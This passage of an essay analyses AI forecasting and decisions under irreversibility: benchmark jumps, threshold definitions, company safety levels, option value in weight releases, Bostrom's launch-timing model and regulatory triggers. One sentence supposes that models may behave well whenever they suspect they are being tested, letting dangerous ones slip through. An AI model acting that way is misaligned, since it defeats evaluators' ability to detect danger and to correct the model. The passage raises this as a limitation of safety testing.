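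Progress can also be too fast for a test to provide much warning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that people could solve all of them, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

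The odds of solving an item (successes divided by failures) therefore rose from less than 0.01 to 2.4 in eight months, roughly doubling every month. At that pace, a score takes about six months to climb from 10% to 90%. A developer who tested once a year could see a score near zero one year and near 100% the next. The March score was correct, but it was very little help in estimating how far away the threshold was.

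The score also depended on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, but below 80% in the other setup. If a company had promised to act at 80%, the choice of setup would have determined whether it had to act.

### How much a date depends on the definition

Forecast dates for more general milestones vary partly because forecasters define them differently. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that if powerful AI seems only a few years away, changing its definition can "easily double or triple" a median forecast.

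Cotra's example is the automation of AI research. AI reaches "adequacy" when research would still make some progress without humans, however badly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would speed research up. Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within a year of that. Two people who accepted this timetable could report that AI would automate research in two years or in five, depending on which threshold they meant.

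The difference between adequacy and supremacy matters when estimating a point of no return. At adequacy, a company could presumably still take the work back, because its researchers would do nearly all of it better than the machines. By supremacy, keeping people involved would slow the company's progress. Neither milestone covers whether the company would be willing to accept that slowdown.

The FRI panel used a much more demanding definition. AI had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming AI meets this definition before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both groups put the chance of it doing so by then at 80%.

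Headlines tend to omit that condition. Under it, the experts give the milestone a 25% chance of arriving before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so they think the milestone is more likely than not by about 2057, not 2050. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but seven years is a large difference for someone planning a treaty.

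The question asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such AI exists, which might be some time after it does. Questions that depend on the panel's own future judgement are easy to misreport, and FRI corrected an earlier report on the panel after readers noticed an error in how it had framed one such question.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel raised its forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-level scale, superforecasters' expected impact rose by 0.39 levels and experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters had underestimated AI more than experts had in the 2022 tournament, so they may be catching up.

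### From an ability to an effect

Even a correct forecast of an AI ability doesn't predict how people will use it. In the biology study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had already matched them, so the experts' answers implied that the risk was five times what they had assumed.

Nobody can check that figure soon, though it is the most important number in the study. An annual risk of 0.3% gives a 97% chance of getting through ten years without such an epidemic, and a risk five times as high, 1.5%, still gives an 86% chance. Ten years without one would favour the lower estimate only slightly, so a forecaster could make an error that large and never discover it.

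In 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to measure how much access to language models improves people's practical laboratory skills, and FRI asked forecasters to predict the results. FRI's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters' predictions were closer to the results than those of specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered the probability they gave to a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

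AI crossed the threshold on a written virology test years before forecasters expected, but a trial of what people could do with it was mildly reassuring. One trial of mid-2025 models can't establish a pattern, and later models are much more capable. Still, the result shows why crossing a capability threshold is weak evidence of harm on its own. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found that AI improved people's performance fivefold, the chance of an outbreak would only double.

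Experts disagree about this step for AI research too. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and FRI, eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted the social effects of several hypothetical test results. They differed widely on how much the same measured ability would speed up progress, a disagreement that more precise tests would not settle.

Whether an effect will be irreversible is harder still to forecast, because it depends on who would try to undo it and how much they would give up to do so. Forecasters could start with narrower questions, such as whether a particular ministry will be able to go two weeks without AI in 2029 and still meet its legal deadlines. A trial without AI would settle the answer, and a few dozen such forecasts would show within several years whether anyone can predict dependence. Forecasters can't build up a track record this way on questions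 about when society as a whole will lose control.

### Whether developers recognise a threshold when they reach it

Thresholds may be hard to recognise when they arrive, as well as hard to forecast. In the clearest cases so far, companies have recognised only that they could no longer be sure they were still below one.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and make model weights harder to steal. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold requiring these protections. The company's tests had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model, but could not for Claude Opus 4.

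OpenAI did much the same two months later. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) treats the agent as having "High" capability in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI extended this approach to hacking in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) applies the safeguards for "High" capability because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

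When measurement is poor, it is sensible for a company to act once it can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and this gives it some warning. Suppose the threshold is a score of 100, tests are accurate to within 10 points, and scores rise by 2 points a month. The company would act at a score of 90, five months before its best estimate reaches 100. If the tests were accurate only to within 30 points, it would act 15 months before. With less accurate tests, the company has to accept the burden of safeguards earlier, so it has a reason to improve the tests but is also tempted to overstate their accuracy.

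This approach suits hosted models, because the company can relax the safeguards if the danger proves smaller than it feared. It also leaves no confirmed date of crossing, so nobody can use these cases to check earlier forecasts of the threshold. Each decision became public when the company launched a product, and by then the model already existed and a thief could have copied its weights.

A crossing can also be missed because nobody has measured human performance. In virology, nobody knew that models had caught up with the best human teams until researchers tested such teams. The estimates of Anthropic's research speed were too close to the threshold to show whether the company had crossed it.

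Cotra expects it to be similarly unclear when AI passes the first threshold for automated research, adequacy. She thinks AI has probably not reached it, but she wouldn't be very surprised to learn that it has. A company could test this directly by stopping all human research and seeing whether its AI agents made any progress over the following months or years. No company would do that while the agents were barely adequate, because people would still do the work far better.

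## How to decide when the threshold cannot be located

Companies and governments have to decide whether to release a model or what to do this year even when they can't tell whether the model will cross a threshold or when a point of no return will come. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly using forests, roads and factories as examples. They found that keeping a choice open has a value of its own, which anyone who takes an irreversible step gives up.

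### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked whether to log an ancient redwood forest or keep it for recreation. Keeping the forest lets the authorities log it later, whereas logging it is permanent. If they expect to learn more about the forest's value, they should be willing to give up some income to wait. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk, because averages leave out the possibility of choosing differently after learning more.

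Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, applied the idea to companies. In his example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86. But if the factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once, because the sales it would lose by waiting outweigh the benefit of knowing the price. Dixit and Pindyck wrote in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that a firm "kills" its option when it invests, and should count the lost option as part of the cost.

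The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose the release would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it would also cause harm worth 150 in the second period.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
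| Wait one period and learn nothing | Releasing would now be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so don't | 0 |
| Release now, with the power to withdraw before any harm | 10 + 0.9 × 10 | 19 |

A developer that considered only releasing now or never would release, because 5 is more than 0. That is the mistake Henry described. Waiting is worth more because the developer avoids the harm if the model is dangerous and loses only one period's benefit if it is safe.

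But waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something. If the delay produces no new evidence, the developer faces the same danger for half the benefit and would have done better to release at the start. Real tests fall between providing no evidence and providing perfect evidence. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but catches only a share d of dangerous models. Waiting is then worth 9 − 14(1 − d), which is more than 5 only if the test catches at least 71% of them. A test might easily catch fewer if models behave well whenever they suspect they are being tested.

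Being able to withdraw the model is worth 10 more than the best irreversible choice (19 compared with 9), so the developer should accept a considerable sacrifice to keep that ability, for example by offering the model only on its own servers. Even if this halved the benefits, the hosted release would be worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, slightly more than waiting. This assumes that the developer notices the danger in time and that nobody steals the weights. Companies can estimate their own sacrifice from the revenue and users they would lose by hosting a model instead of publishing it.

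The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in a straight line. Publishing weights is all-or-nothing, but a hospital can use AI to read 10% of its scans or 60%. Economists have disputed whether the prospect of learning always favours caution when choices are a matter of degree. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that it usually does, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Still, the case for waiting is more secure for a weight release than for gradual adoption.

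### When delay is irreversible too

Holding a model back also has effects that nobody can undo. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every choice is irreversible in the trivial sense that nobody can get the time back, but that precautions can also cause large irreversible losses. A country that cuts its use of fossil fuels can't recover the money it spends on new equipment, and it may turn to nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own. Option value doesn't automatically favour caution, because regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility" and have to compare the likely losses on each side.

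The advice to wait is also ambiguous, because a developer that waits keeps its model unpublished, while a government that waits lets developers publish. Sunstein discusses the judge Richard Posner's argument that modest cuts in emissions now would buy an option to stop global warming more cheaply later. An early rule on releases could likewise keep more choices open than it closes.

Delay can cost lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately would then raise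 life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom then allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time. If the chance of catastrophe is p today and falls at a continuous rate r, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

t = ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)] / r

where m₀ is the current yearly death rate of 1/40, and m₁ is the rate of 1/1,400 after a successful launch. If t is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

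| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

When safety research progresses very slowly, the optimal delay in the model is zero, even at a 50% risk. Likewise, in the release example, waiting is pointless if it provides no new information.

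These results depend heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to 33%. Bostrom also counts only people already alive, which he acknowledges leaves out important considerations. He showed in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances, though Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

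Bostrom's model and the release example both measure every outcome on a single scale. Sunstein argues that when people call a loss irreversible, they often mean that what is lost is unique, as when a species dies out, and that no amount of another good would replace it. Someone who rejects a 20% risk of human extinction in exchange for longer lives may be objecting for this reason, and a better estimate of life expectancy would not answer them. In most decisions about AI, both the possible harm and the possible benefit are much smaller. Holding back one model for three months delays what that model adds to existing ones, rather than a cure for ageing.

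A company that waits may also lose its lead permanently. Suppose that, in the release example, a rival publishes an equivalent model first with probability k. The rival would then get all the benefit, while the developer would still suffer any harm. For the developer, waiting is worth 9(1 − k) − 15k, which is more than 5 only if k is below one in six. The public benefits whoever publishes, so for the public waiting is worth 9(1 − k) + 5k, which is never less than 5. Developers may therefore rush when everyone else would prefer them to wait, and a rule binding them all could help. Without one, Bostrom thinks the leading company could use some of its lead to take extra precautions. That pause would end by itself once a competitor caught up, but current leads are only a few months.

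Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality* that regulation, too, is often hard to change once a government has adopted it. They cite a 1992 US law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Bostrom worries that a brief pause in AI development could become a permanent ban, because officials might decide to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived. Chips and methods might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance abruptly once the pause ended. Carlsmith, who wants governments to gain the ability to restrain AI, shares this concern.

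Decisions not to regulate can be as hard to reverse as decisions to regulate. In 2025, Congress considered stopping US states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, although the final version shortened this to five. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress would probably not have reversed the ban or replaced the state laws with federal ones, since only 27 of its bills became law in 2023. The measure would have been a long commitment made with little information, even if its supporters saw it as a way to avoid premature rules.

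### Acting before the evidence arrives

No single rule suits every way of crossing a point of no return, whether by a deliberate act such as publishing weights, by accumulation or by discovery.

| Rule | Suits crossing by | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act early and conservatively | Accumulation and discovery | Lost chip sales, less private ownership of chips, more monitoring |
| Build the capacity to regulate | Discovery | Public money and scarce experts |
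| Commit in advance to act at a threshold | Act and discovery | Little at first, then delayed or lost benefits |
| Set expiry dates | Accumulation | Repeated reviews and less certainty for investors |
| Use several suppliers | Accumulation | Duplicate contracts, testing and software |
| Rehearse withdrawal | Accumulation | Lower output during exercises |

Most of the early measures Barnett wants governments to take would give them the option to restrain AI later. Governments would require that new chips work only when their location can be verified, and would encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. They would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that seem unlikely to accept inspections. These measures suit accumulation, because chips spread one sale at a time and are much easier to keep together than to collect again. They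 also help with discovery, since a government that knows where the chips are could halt training if researchers found a worrying ability in a smaller model.

Barnett calls the costs "relatively small" but doesn't estimate them. Chipmakers would lose some sales, and universities and small firms would depend more on a few cloud companies.

Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study a finished AGI system, with very rapid gains for weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year. Under Barnett's analysis, a pause just before deployment might protect the public from an unsafe system, but it would come too late to preserve the option of global restraint, because a dangerous model would already exist. Which of them is right depends largely on whether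 a developer can contain such a system while studying it, and on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems.

Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the ability to regulate advanced AI without yet imposing heavy restrictions on it. They think that within ten years AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that a competent regulator would take years to build. Governments would hire experts, test models, protect whistleblowers, help companies secure their model weights, and require them to report on risks. The burden on companies could be very light. Winter and Bullock say one abandoned US rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

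Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the expense. But the same argument would justify nearly any measure with a small chance of helping, and it gives no way to choose between them. Governments also can't buy unlimited expertise, because only a limited number of people can evaluate a frontier model, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do.

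Capacity is useful for discovery because it helps a government learn quickly and understand what it has learned. In the release example, it raises the share of dangerous models that a test catches. It helps less with deliberate acts, because an agency that learns of a dangerous release the day before still needs the power to stop it. Winter and Bullock are wary of giving governments more emergency powers. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example of how officials can abuse them, but acknowledge that a government might need to take the same kinds of action in a real emergency.

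Critics may also fear that a regulator with more capacity will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that testing models or protecting whistleblowers gives officials few opportunities for abuse. Their answer is convincing for those measures, but less so for any power to block a release.

Barnett also wants reporting and whistleblower protection, so the two approaches overlap. But Winter and Bullock reject a treaty against frontier development as unrealistic and bad policy. Even a capable national regulator could not recover chips that had already spread abroad. Winter and Bullock's strategy also assumes that governments will have time to act once the danger is clear, which Barnett doubts.

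### Triggers and expiry dates

Winter and Bullock also suggest conditional rules that apply only after a specified trigger. Such a rule can let an agency stop a release without giving it a general power to intervene. It suits deberate acts, such as putting weights online, because someone can check the condition beforehand. It also suits discovery if tests can detect the ability in question. Until the trigger occurs, the rule requires little beyond testing. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results change what they do. This is more likely if the company or government commits in advance, before a finished product and an impatient rival make stopping harder.

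The trigger can quickly become obsolete. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have needed to pass another one to change the limit. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, although this gives unelected officials more power.

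A trigger also has to specify how much evidence is enough. In the release example, once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 14 (about 7%), waiting for a perfect test is better than releasing. A developer that promised to wait only if its model was "probably" dangerous would release far too often. The right figure depends on the stakes and on what the developer would learn by waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic applied a similarly low standard of proof when they added safeguards to models that they could not show to be below a threshold.

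When change accumulates gradually, there is no obvious moment to trigger a decision, but an expiry date can create one. If a hospital's permission to use an AI system ends after two years, its board has to decide whether to renew it, whereas an open-ended contract continues unless the board decides to stop. The expiry date has to come before dependence begins. In the earlier example of a hospital whose endurance without AI falls while its replacement time grows, dependence begins after three years, so a five-year contract would end two years too late. Suppliers may charge more for short contracts, and a busy board might renew them without much thought. Expiry dates also don't help with model weights that a developer has already published.

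Expiry dates can also make restrictions easier to reverse. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese AI projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. A pause with an end date is less likely to become permanent, because extending it would take a new agreement. But both sides would also know when it ended, and a company might spend the pause preparing to train a much larger model immediately afterwards.

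Using several suppliers would make a forced switch like the Pentagon's easier, but it requires testing and maintaining more than one system and doesn't prepare an institution to work without AI. Rehearsing withdrawal does, and managers can estimate the lost output. The office that handles 100 cases a day with AI and 70 without it would handle 25,000 cases with AI in a year of 250 working days. A five-day exercise without AI would reduce that by 150 cases, or 0.6%. Working without AI one day a week, to keep staff in practice, would reduce it by 1,500 cases, or 6%.

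Suppose this weekly practice keeps the office's unaided output at 70 cases a day, and that it would otherwise fall to 50. If the office lost its AI, its backlog would then reach 600 cases, the point of serious harm, in 20 days instead of 12. The office gives up 1,500 cases a year for eight extra days to find a substitute. That isn't worthwhile if a replacement would take two days or two months, but it is if one would take about two and a half weeks and a sudden loss of AI is reasonably likely.
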